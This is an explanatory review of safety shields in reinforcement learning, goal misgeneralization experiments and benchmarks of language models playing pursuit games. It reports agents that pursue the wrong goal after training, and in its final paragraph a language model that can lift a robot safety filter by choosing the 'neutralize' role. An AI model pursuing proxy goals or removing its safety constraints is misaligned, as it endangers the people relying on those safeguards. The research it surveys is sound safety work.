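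The formula assumes that the guard plays as safely as possible after the current move. The risk of 0.01 for trying to catch the intruder is therefore correct only if the guard heads for the target after a failed attempt. Here the shield ensures that it does, because once the intruder is at (2, 5), stepping onto the target has a risk of 0.1 and every other action has a risk of 1, so the fallback rule allows only the step onto the target.

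### Before or after the choice

A *pre-shield* acts before the agent chooses, giving it a list of allowed actions to pick from. This works only with learning algorithms that can handle such a list.

A *post-shield* checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is too risky. The replacement could be a fixed safe action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest Q-value. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, but Pranger and Könighofer warn that the replacements can bias what the agent learns. Suppose the guard chooses to move down and the shield moves it up onto the target instead. If the algorithm records the good result under "down", the guard learns to value a move that would have lost the game.

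### MiniGridSafe

Building the model has been one of the main obstacles to using shields, because it usually requires a specialized modelling language. In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer released two tools to make this easier. MiniGridSafe adds slippery tiles and other moving agents to MiniGrid, a popular library of grid worlds. It also generates the model automatically. TempestPy computes the shield from that model and connects it to standard learning software.

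In one test game, an agent has to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary on patrol. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 for every step. The adversary follows a fixed route, but the safety model allows for any move, so the shield protects against the worst possible adversary as well as the actual one. The threshold is zero, so the shield blocks every action that could let such an adversary force a capture, as long as a safer action is available.

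Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with and without the shield, using versions of PPO, and averaged each result over five runs. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and the adversary kept catching it throughout training. They present these results as curves without exact figures.

The shield helped with the task as well as with safety. It already handled avoiding the adversary, so the agent only had to learn the way to the goal. The unshielded agent had to learn both avoidance and the route from a reward it rarely received.

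In a second game, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. Here the unshielded agent did learn to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept slipping into the lava throughout training. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the agent further from the lava. With these shields, it earned a high reward early on and had only a few accidents.

TempestPy's main limitation is that it lists every state of the model separately, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to replace the list with a more compact, symbolic description.

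### Evade, Avoid and Intercept

In MiniGridSafe, the shield knows where the adversary is. Carr and colleagues had earlier built shields for games in which the agent often does not. Three of their six games involve other moving robots:

| Game | Task | Rewards | View | States | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evade | Reach a door while a faster robot gives chase | 10 for the door | 2 cells, or the whole board if the agent scans instead of moving | 4,232 | 142 seconds |
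| Avoid | Reach the opposite corner past patrolling robots whose speed varies | 1,000 for the goal, −1,000 if caught, −1 per step | 3 cells | 5,976 | 167 seconds |
| Intercept | Meet a robot before it leaves by one of two exits | 1,000 for meeting it, −1,000 if it escapes, −1 per step | 1 cell, plus a corridor in the centre | 4,705 | 116 seconds |

The agent is an evader in the first two games and a guard in the third.

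The shield keeps a list of all the states the game could be in, given what the agent has seen and done. It allows a move only if the move is safe in every state on the list, however unlikely the state. It therefore needs no probabilities, only information about which moves are possible.

The shield also keeps the agent away from dead ends, positions from which it can no longer be sure of reaching its goal. Otherwise an agent could avoid every collision by walking into a corner that it could never safely leave. The shield cannot make the agent go to the goal, but an agent that keeps trying every allowed action will eventually reach it with probability one. There is no limit on how long this takes.

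Carr and colleagues also tested what happens when the shield is removed after 1,000 training episodes, either suddenly or by applying it less and less often. The average numbers of violations over the six games were:

| Shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

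An agent that has always had a shield has never needed to learn which moves are dangerous, so if the shield disappears suddenly, it has to learn by failing. Phasing the shield out lets the agent learn from a few mistakes while the shield still blocks most of the others. This did not prevent every violation, though, so a designer who needs the guarantee has to keep the shield on.

In Avoid, an unshielded agent stayed safe without doing its task. It remained in a corner that the patrols could not reach and took the step penalty until time ran out, for a return of about −100. The best possible return was 991.

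Information about hidden positions accounted for only part of the shield's benefit. Carr and colleagues gave some unshielded agents the list of possible states as an extra input. The list sped up learning, but less than a shield did, and these agents still broke the safety rule. In Obstacle, a maze with hidden traps, an unshielded agent also received the list of moves the shield would have allowed. It still did much worse than a shielded agent that saw only the ordinary observations.

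### Why the shield barely helped in Evade

In Evade, the shielded agent earned hardly more reward than the unshielded one. Carr and colleagues attribute this to the shield often leaving the agent's choice unrestricted and to the agent usually having good alternatives when a move was blocked. It could make another move that was just as good, or scan the board to locate the robot, which reduced the number of possible states. In one episode, the shield blocked a step south and the agent went east instead. Later the shield blocked both south and east, and the agent scanned.

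The blocked moves were also unlikely to end in a collision. The shield rules out any move that could cause one, but an agent that takes a very small risk usually doesn't collide, so its average reward stays about the same.

Finally, the shield does not show the agent where to go. An agent that moved at random reached the door in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. Despite this large relative improvement, the shielded agent still received very little feedback because it rarely reached the door.

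The average reward in Evade is thus a poor measure of the shield's effect on safety. The number of collisions in that game would be a better measure, but the violation counts above are averages over all six games, three of which have no moving opponent.

In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) found a similar gap between safety and performance in a game about defending a computer network. They solved the game backwards to check whether the defender had a safe strategy against every permitted attack, then trained both sides with the shield on. Two network layouts passed the check with almost identical structural scores, but the defender kept an average of 23% of the computers clean in one and 81% in the other.

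### Dividing the board into parts

The time needed to compute a shield grows quickly with the size of the board, especially when the agent cannot see everything. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore divides the games into parts and computes a shield for each. For Evade and Intercept, it cuts the board into quarters and makes one part for each combination of the agent's quarter and its opponent's, which gives 16 parts.

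Each part also includes the states just outside it, so its shield can check whether a move across the boundary leads straight to a failure. The neighbouring part's shield covers what happens after that. During play, the agent may take an action only if the shield for every part it might be in allows it.

| Game | Board | States in the whole game | Time for a single shield (seconds) | States per part | Time for all the parts (seconds) |
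|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evade | 6 × 6 | 4,232 | 142 | 1,833 | 120 |
| Evade | 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 2,501 | 213 |
| Evade | 10 × 10 | 16,391 | Over 100,000 | 7,121 | 1,609 |
| Evade | 16 × 16 | Not computed in time | Over 100,000 | 14,501 | 9,601 |
| Intercept | 7 × 7 | 4,705 | 116 | 2,501 | 32 |
| Intercept | 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 | 4,705 | 450 |
| Intercept | 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Over 100,000 | 10,032 | 4,601 |

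Dividing the game saved little time on the smallest Evade board, but it cut the time on the 10 × 10 board from more than a day to 27 minutes.

The table supports a smaller gain in game size over a single shield than the two orders of magnitude that Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu claim for their method. The largest game with a single shield had 10,368 states, and the largest game of known size that needed the parts had 49,235, about five times as many. The 16 × 16 version of Evade is probably larger still, but the program could not count its states in time.

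Agents with the divided shields never broke the safety rule. They succeeded in 75% of runs during training, compared with 90% for a single shield, and both reached 95% after training. Agents without a shield reached 40%. The violation counts for the unshielded agents, 3,153 and 1,023, are probably not new measurements, because they are identical to those from 2022 even though the earlier study averaged over six games and this one used four.

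### How much risk to allow

A shield can be too cautious. With a threshold of zero, it blocks every action that adds any chance of failure, which may be most actions on a slippery board. In Refuel, another of the 2022 games, a rover had to cross a board without running out of fuel. When episodes were very short, the unshielded rover did better because it risked continuing on its remaining fuel, while the shielded one kept turning back to recharge.

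Raising the threshold gives the agent more freedom, but the threshold applies to each action separately, so the risk accumulates. If a shield with a 5% threshold lets a guard take a 5% risk on each of 20 steps, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), Heck, Macák and colleagues asked whether a better shield could avoid this problem. Ideally, a shield would keep the total risk within a limit and never interfere with a policy that already respects that limit. If the limit is zero, an ordinary shield does both. They proved that for any limit between 0 and 1, there are games in which no shield can do both.

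The same argument applies to the guard. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the intruder comes from the left or the right, and the designer accepts a 50% chance of a breach. A guard that defends only one side meets this limit, but a guard that defends neither always fails. Now suppose the intruder comes from the right and the guard does nothing. The shield has no way to determine whether this guard would have defended the left. If the shield intervenes, it may interfere with an acceptable policy, and if it doesn't, it may allow a policy that always fails.

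A shield therefore has to give up some of the agent's freedom or some safety. Heck and colleagues built shields that give up as little freedom as possible. These shields record the choices they have allowed in each history of play, and allow a new choice only if the total risk would stay within the limit even if an agent used all the allowed choices in the riskiest way.

They tested the shields on small boards, including a 13 × 8 board on which a delivery drone could crash. One drone had learned to pursue its reward without regard to safety, and crashed in 24% of episodes. The designer's limit was 20%:

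| Shield | Chance of a crash | Share of the drone's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero risk | 0% | 21% |
| Threshold for each action | 24% | Practically all |
| Total risk, built from recorded play | 20% | 66% |
| Total risk, built during play | 16% | 54% |

The shield with a threshold for each action did nothing useful here, and the zero-risk shield blocked about four-fifths of the drone's choices. The two shields that limited total risk met the requirement and left the drone much more freedom than the zero-risk shield did. That advantage disappeared when the drone moved at random on the same board, where all three of these shields allowed 72% of its choices.

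### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees hold only if the model is correct. Suppose the guard's steps on the 5 × 5 board fail 30% of the time, but the model assumes 10%. The risk of trying to catch the intruder is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is above the threshold of 0.05. The shield would still allow the move, because it calculates the risk as 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The shields for Evade, Avoid and Intercept use no probabilities, so this error does not affect them. But the designer still has to know every possible move. If the pursuer can move diagonally and the model leaves this out, the agent can be caught even with the shield on. Including moves that never happen makes a shield against collisions more cautious but no less safe.

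A designer who does not know the probabilities can estimate them from trials. If the true failure rate is 10%, there is a 35% chance that none of the guard's first 10 trial steps fails. The estimated failure rate would then be zero, and the shield would treat staying at (3, 4) as perfectly safe when the true risk is 10%.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimate with an interval and assume the worst probabilities within it. If one trial step in 10 fails, a standard 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.3% to 44.5%. In the worst case, trying to catch the intruder has a risk of 0.445², or about 0.2, which exceeds a threshold of 0.05. If 100 steps in 1,000 fail, the interval narrows to about 8.2% to 12.0%. The worst-case risk falls to about 0.014, so the shield allows the attempt. A full game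 needs wider intervals, because all of them must be correct at once with 95% confidence.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this on two versions of each of three environments, including Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. Shields built from simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required level of safety when there were few samples. The robust shields met the requirement but reduced the agent's reward somewhat. On a slippery version of Pacman, however, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. With more samples, the robust shields performed almost as well as a shield built from the true probabilities.

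Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, so the measured rates are rough and the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence. But the guarantee requires samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so the method depends on a simulator or on data from earlier accidents. The guarantee also assumes that the probabilities are fixed. An intruder that is still learning changes them, and the researchers leave games against such opponents to future work.

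### Shields that learn their model

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) skip the separate sampling stage. Their agent is given the possible results of each action at the start, but not their probabilities. It trains with Q-learning and counts the results of each action. Every 1,000 episodes, a program uses the counts to update the intervals and compute a new shield.

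A cautious shield can prevent its own improvement. It cannot distinguish actions known to be dangerous from actions the agent has rarely tried, so it blocks both, and the agent never collects the data that would show the rarely tried actions to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random. In an episode of 100 steps, this leaves the agent unprotected about five times.

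They ran each set-up 100 times in five environments. In most of them, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield that knew the true probabilities. The improvement over no shield was largest where dangerous behaviour earned high rewards. In one environment, the agent collected rewards near a gravity well that could pull it in. The final policy was unsafe in 99% of episodes without a shield and in about 4% with the adaptive one, but its average reward fell from 30 to 8. With the shield that knew the true probabilities, the agent was about as safe and its average reward was 20, so much of the loss came from the adaptive shield being too cautious.

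In the environment closest to a pursuit game, an aircraft must avoid another plane whose altitude changes at random. The final policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. A moving opponent takes more data to learn than a fixed obstacle, so the shield seldom found an action that met the threshold and mostly fell back on the least risky ones. Assuming the worst-case probabilities did not always help. The agent had flown its usual route often, so the probability intervals there were narrow, and the shield kept the agent on that route even if a safer one remained untried.

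Updating the shield more often could also make training less safe. When the researchers updated it every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 8% to 13% for the aircraft and from 4.5% to about 10% for an agent that had to get past a stationary predator.

How far the shield looks ahead also matters. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk on each of 100 steps. A shield that looked 75 or fewer steps ahead let the agent take the risky road, and 40% of episodes ended in a failure. A shield that looked 100 steps ahead blocked that road, and the failures stopped.

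## Does safe play survive a change in the game?

A policy can be safe in the game it trained on and still fail when the opponent, the board or the length of the episode changes. Researchers test for this by freezing the trained policy, changing the game and measuring the difference. In one well-known experiment, the only change was a longer game.

### Monster Gridworld

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play Monster Gridworld, a game on a 14 × 14 board. The board starts with the agent, five apples, five monsters and five shield items. The agent picks up shield items for protection, and they are unrelated to the shields that block an agent's dangerous moves. The agent sees the whole board and knows how many shield items it is carrying, up to ten.

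An apple earns 1 point. Meeting a monster costs 1 point if the agent has no shield item. If it has one, the monster and the item disappear and the agent loses no points. Picking up a shield item earns nothing. The monsters chase the agent, and on each turn they have a 20% chance of moving twice. They average 1.2 cells per turn, so the agent cannot outrun them for long. Its best policy is to concentrate on shield items while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone.

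Shah and colleagues trained ten agents on episodes of 25 steps, ten on 100 and ten on 200, each agent for at least 3 billion steps. For each length, they dropped the best and worst agents and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps.

The agents trained on 25 steps collected more shield items and fewer apples than those trained on 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so these agents had learned to go for shield items. Later in the episode, they had often destroyed all the monsters, but they kept collecting shield items that were now useless. They still collected some apples, and their behaviour fell between the best policy and a policy of always preferring shield items. The agents trained on 100 steps had seen boards without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shield items only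 about as often as an agent moving at random.

### Why the correct reward did not prevent this

The reward function was right, and the same in training and in the test, so this is a robustness problem in the terms of "AI Safety Gridworlds". The agents trained on 25 steps even had some evidence against their mistake, since they ate some apples and never earned a point for a shield item.

The rules "always prefer shield items" and "prefer shield items while there are monsters" lead to the same moves until the last monster disappears. Only after that can the second rule earn more reward. Suppose the monsters are gone on 1% of training steps, and an agent following the first rule collects 0.1 fewer apples on each of those steps. Over a 25-step episode, it collects an average of 0.025 fewer apples, a difference easily hidden by the variation from the monsters' random movements. In a 200-step episode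 with no monsters for the last 150 steps, it collects 15 fewer apples.

In this kind of failure, called *goal misgeneralization*, the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal. "Goal" here describes the agent's behavior, and the definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. The paper argues that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, because a capable agent can reach much worse states than an incompetent one.

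The mistake was harmless in Monster Gridworld because there were no monsters left to hurt the agent. Only the count of apples revealed the problem; counting collisions would not have revealed it. The opposite mistake would be dangerous. An agent trained mostly on boards without monsters might learn to prefer apples and still prefer them while monsters attacked it.

Langosco and colleagues found a similar pattern in a maze where an agent used up one key to open each chest and earned a reward for each chest it opened. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

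More varied training can prevent such mistakes, but the amount of variation needed differs between games. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Agents learned to run to the end and often ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze with cheese near one corner, however, agents kept heading for the corner unless the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region during training.

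These experiments show that goal misgeneralization is possible, but not how common it is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it.

### Too many boards for a table

Could the agent avoid the problem by learning the right move for every board separately? At the start of Monster Gridworld, the agent can be in any of 196 cells. The five monsters occupy five of the remaining 195 cells, the shield items five of the next 190, and the apples five of the next 185. The agent can carry from 0 to 10 shield items. If no two objects share a cell, the number of configurations is

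196 × C(195, 5) × C(190, 5) × C(185, 5) × 11 ≈ 1.6 × 10³¹

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five cells from n. This leaves out all the boards on which some objects have already disappeared.

A table with one eight-byte number per configuration would take about 10³² bytes. Even if an agent never saw the same board twice, 3 billion training steps would cover fewer than one in 10²¹ configurations. The agent therefore has to use a network that generalizes from the boards it has seen to those it has not. Several rules can fit the training data equally well, and the network may follow the wrong one on new boards.

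### Searching for the revealing boards

One solution is to find and train on boards where the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied this with a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner works almost as well as going to the cheese.

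They proved that ordinary training can end with the wrong goal if levels that distinguish it from the right goal are rare enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, 1% of training levels distinguish the two goals, and training stops within 0.01 of the best average return. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 on each of those levels, so its average loss is at most 0.01 and training can stop. If the goals differ on 90% of the levels it meets later, and it loses more than 0.5 on each of those, its average loss there is more than 0.45.

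The alternative is to train on the levels where the agent has the most *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and its own:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is a level, V is the expected return, π is the agent's policy, and the maximum is over all policies π′. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so a program that searches for high regret will find those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best on any mix of the available levels.

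Searching for the levels with the lowest return would be less useful, because it could select levels that no agent can win, such as boards in a guarding game where no guard could reach the target in time. The guard's regret on those boards is zero, so a search for high regret would leave them out.

In their experiments, training on randomly chosen levels led to goal misgeneralization. Existing regret-based methods were more robust but did not always prevent it, because they only approximate the ideal search. The method also requires levels that distinguish the goals and a correct reward on those levels. In Monster Gridworld, a designer could provide these levels by starting some episodes without monsters.

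### What a tester can change

A tester can make at least five kinds of change to a pursuit game. For the guard on the 5 × 5 board, they could be:

| Change | Example | What a worse result might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | An intruder that waits for the guard to move away | The guard has learned the habits of its training opponent |
| Speed | An intruder that sometimes moves two cells | The guard judges danger by distance alone |
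| Walls | A wall between the guard and the target | The guard has memorized routes or ignores obstacles |
| Board size | A 7 × 7 board | The guard relies on particular cells or does not plan far enough ahead |
| Episode length | 100 steps instead of 20 | The guard has never learned what to do after the usual time limit |

The hardest change of opponent is to train a new intruder against the frozen guard, which measures how exploitable the guard is.

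A change to the game may make it harder for any guard, so a worse result does not always mean the policy generalized badly. Suppose a faster intruder raises the breach rate from 5% to 30%. If the best possible guard would let this intruder in 25% of the time, the trained guard's weaker play accounts for only 5 of those 30 percentage points. To get a baseline, the tester needs to solve the new game or train another guard on it. In Monster Gridworld, the agents trained on 200 steps provided the baseline.

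A larger board can also make learning harder. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) counts the states of a game with two predators and two prey. The game has about 280,000 states on a 5 × 5 board and 11.3 million on an 8 × 8 board, about 40 times as many. An agent trained for the same number of steps on each board would see a much smaller share of the larger board's states.

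Changing the walls after training can show whether an agent adapts its route. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a gate is open throughout training but stays closed until the third step of the test. An agent that has memorized its moves may walk into the closed gate, while one that plans ahead can wait or go around.

Lu and colleagues tested their pursuit policies on graphs not seen in training. In one example, two trained pursuers caught a strong evader on a new dungeon map. Two pursuers that always took the shortest path to the evader got stuck in a loop from step 9 to step 29. A trained evader also led shortest-path pursuers into such loops, although it had never trained against them. These are individual examples, so they show that the policies can transfer to new maps and opponents, but not how reliably.

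### A Pac-Man agent on new mazes

In *Where It Breaks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) reported a test with clearer numbers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that handles both text and images, to play Pac-Man from text descriptions of the maze. The agent had three extra lives and had to collect all the pellets within 512 moves while ghosts chased it.

Before training, the model cleared none of 96 games on eight mazes reserved for testing. After training, it cleared 78, or 81%. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same eight mazes to choose which version of the model to report. An earlier version had cleared 77 games, and a version between those two had cleared only 61.

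They then tried the two earlier versions on a harder set of mazes, with a different size and layout and 192 pellets instead of 118. Both versions cleared 0 of 96. What the agent had learned carried over to new mazes of the same difficulty but not to the harder ones. Since the size, layout and pellet count all changed at once, the result does not show which of them caused the failure. An uncleared game could also mean either that the ghosts caught the agent or that it ran out of moves.

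The training results were misleading because this agent had practised too many endings, much as the Monster Gridworld agents had practised too many openings. Late in training, many games restarted from positions saved shortly before the agent had died. In one batch, the agent cleared all 192 games. But of the 132 that restarted from saved positions at the final level of difficulty, 96 began with 15 or fewer pellets left, including 48 with only one.

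In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the model screenshots and a supporting program that proposed routes, checked their risks and carried out the model's choice. They ran 64 games in each condition, all on one fixed map. Without any change to the model, better risk checks and a rule to keep to the chosen route raised the number of clears from 40 to 62 (97%) when the rules allowed the ghosts to catch it three times, and from 7 to 27 (42%) when it had no extra lives. The result without extra lives is more informative for a safety test.

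### Language models and the monster

Models such as GPT and Gemini can also play pursuit games without being trained on them. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models from 2025 or earlier on ten games, including Monster Hunt. In this game, two players share a 5 × 5 board with two apples and a monster that always moves towards the nearer player. Eating an apple earns 2 points. A player that meets the monster alone loses 2 points and reappears in a random cell. If the players meet it together, each earns 5 points.

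Whether an agent should approach the monster depends on how likely its partner is to join in. If that probability is p, the expected reward for approaching is 5p − 2(1 − p), or 7p − 2. This is more than the 2 points for an apple only if p is above 4/7, or about 57%.

Xu and colleagues measured three abilities separately. The first was reading the board from an image, and the second was predicting the other player's next move. The third was playing well, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a near-perfect player 100. Some of the results for Monster Hunt were:

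| Player | Reading the board | Predicting the next move | Playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 80.2% | 57.5% | 24.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 74.9% | 41.5% | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 79.0% | 27.2% | 19.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 without reasoning | 93.1% | 30.5% | 0.7 |
| Random | 0% | 29.3% | 0 |
| Human participants | – | – | 66.0 |

The model that was best at reading the board played barely better than random, so reading the board was not its main problem. The human average comes from 26 students.

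A player can score low and still play safely. Players score highest by fighting the monster together, but o3 tended to make the more cautious choice of eating apples alone. Qwen2.5-VL-72B took the risk of cooperating more often than o3 and scored only slightly lower. A safety test would have to report how often each player met the monster alone.

Reinforcement learning agents can also get stuck with a cautious policy in such games. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) describe their method in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* as the first to learn the best policy in this family of games without special knowledge of them. The method makes each new policy differ from those already found, so learning does not keep returning to the same safe but modest strategy.

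### Chase games in text

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GVGAI-LLM*, gave language models 118 small arcade games as grids of text characters, along with the rules. They first tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on up to five levels of each game, with two attempts per level. It won about 10% overall. Its results on five games with pursuit or enemies were:

| Game | Games won | Steps that had a meaningful effect |
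|---|---|---|
| Chase | 0% | 56% |
| Cops | 0% | 47% |
| Boulderchase | 0% | 52% |
| Pacman | 0% | 0% |
| Survivezombies | 20% | 77% |

A step counts as meaningful if it changes the score or the board and does not simply undo a recent move. The model lost every game of Chase and Pacman, but over half of its steps in Chase were meaningful, while none were in Pacman. A win rate of zero could therefore result from either poor decisions or a failure to play.

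Newer models did much better on the six games Li and colleagues used to compare models. In 2026 results, Gemini-3-flash won 76% of its games of Zelda, an action-adventure game, and 80% of Aliens, a shooting game, while GPT-4o-mini won 0% and 8%. Each result comes from only 25 games, so the 95% interval for the 76% runs from 57% to 89%. None of the nine models won a game of Boulderdash, which combines fast enemies with falling boulders, although a conventional planning program won 56%. The comparison did not include Chase, Cops or Pacman, so the old zeros on those games are weak evidence of what newer models could do.

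### Misreading the board or choosing badly

A model that steps next to a monster may have misread the monster's position, failed to predict its move, or chosen the move despite the risk. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the causes can be hard to tell apart. In one Monster Hunt example, a model wrongly predicted that the red player would step up to eat an apple. A monster was on the apple, and the player stepped down to escape. The model's answer did not mention the monster, so the model could have missed it in the image or detected it and left it out of its reasoning.

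*Lost in the Grid* (2026) separates these possibilities by giving models the same board as an image and as text, with otherwise identical instructions. It uses Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, where a program can calculate the right answer to each question. The same method would work for the guard. Suppose every test board has a safe move, as confirmed by solving the game. If the guard chooses a safe move on 60% of boards when it sees an image and 75% when it reads the positions as text, then reading the image accounts for 15 percentage points of the failures. The other 25 points remain even with text.

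Models still misread some boards presented as text. Li and colleagues found that models confused rows with columns, turned the board upside down or treated distant objects as neighbours. Labelling each object with its coordinates did not significantly improve GPT-4o-mini's win rate. Some models also walked repeatedly into a wall between them and a key. They appeared to have located the key but could not plan a way round the wall. The longest run of ineffective steps averaged 137 in games the models lost and 14 in games they won.

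Other results suggest that misreading is only part of the problem. When Xu and colleagues replaced images with text in three of their games, the models played only slightly better. In *AtariBench* (2026), a judge examined 300 turns from Atari games and identified 106 failures. Errors in following or predicting motion accounted for 41, poor decisions or control for 27, mistakes about spatial relations for 19, and visual misreading for only 15. The sample had just five turns per model and game, so these numbers are a rough guide. But predicting motion is central to pursuit, where a model can read every cell correctly and still step into a pursuer's path.

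Accuracy in reading a board also does not measure how dangerous the errors are. Wang and colleagues trained their model to copy whole Pac-Man mazes from screenshots, and the best version copied 80% without a mistake. A single wrong cell counts as a failure, whether it is a pellet in a distant corner or a ghost next to the agent. A model can also get a safe result after misreading the board, like the language model that earned a high safety score by mistaking a stopping tile for something to collect.

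Designers can limit the damage by leaving the individual moves to conventional software. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulation where robots move continuously instead of on a grid. A language model gives each defending robot a role, such as guarding the boundary or capturing an intruder, and a separate controller moves the robot. A safety filter makes robots with the capturing role keep their distance from the intruder, so a capture takes at least two robots. But if the model chooses the role "neutralize", the filter drops this restriction and lets the robot ram the intruder, which destroys both. The language model can therefore remove a safety rule by choosing a role, even if it has read the situation correctly and the controller works perfectly.
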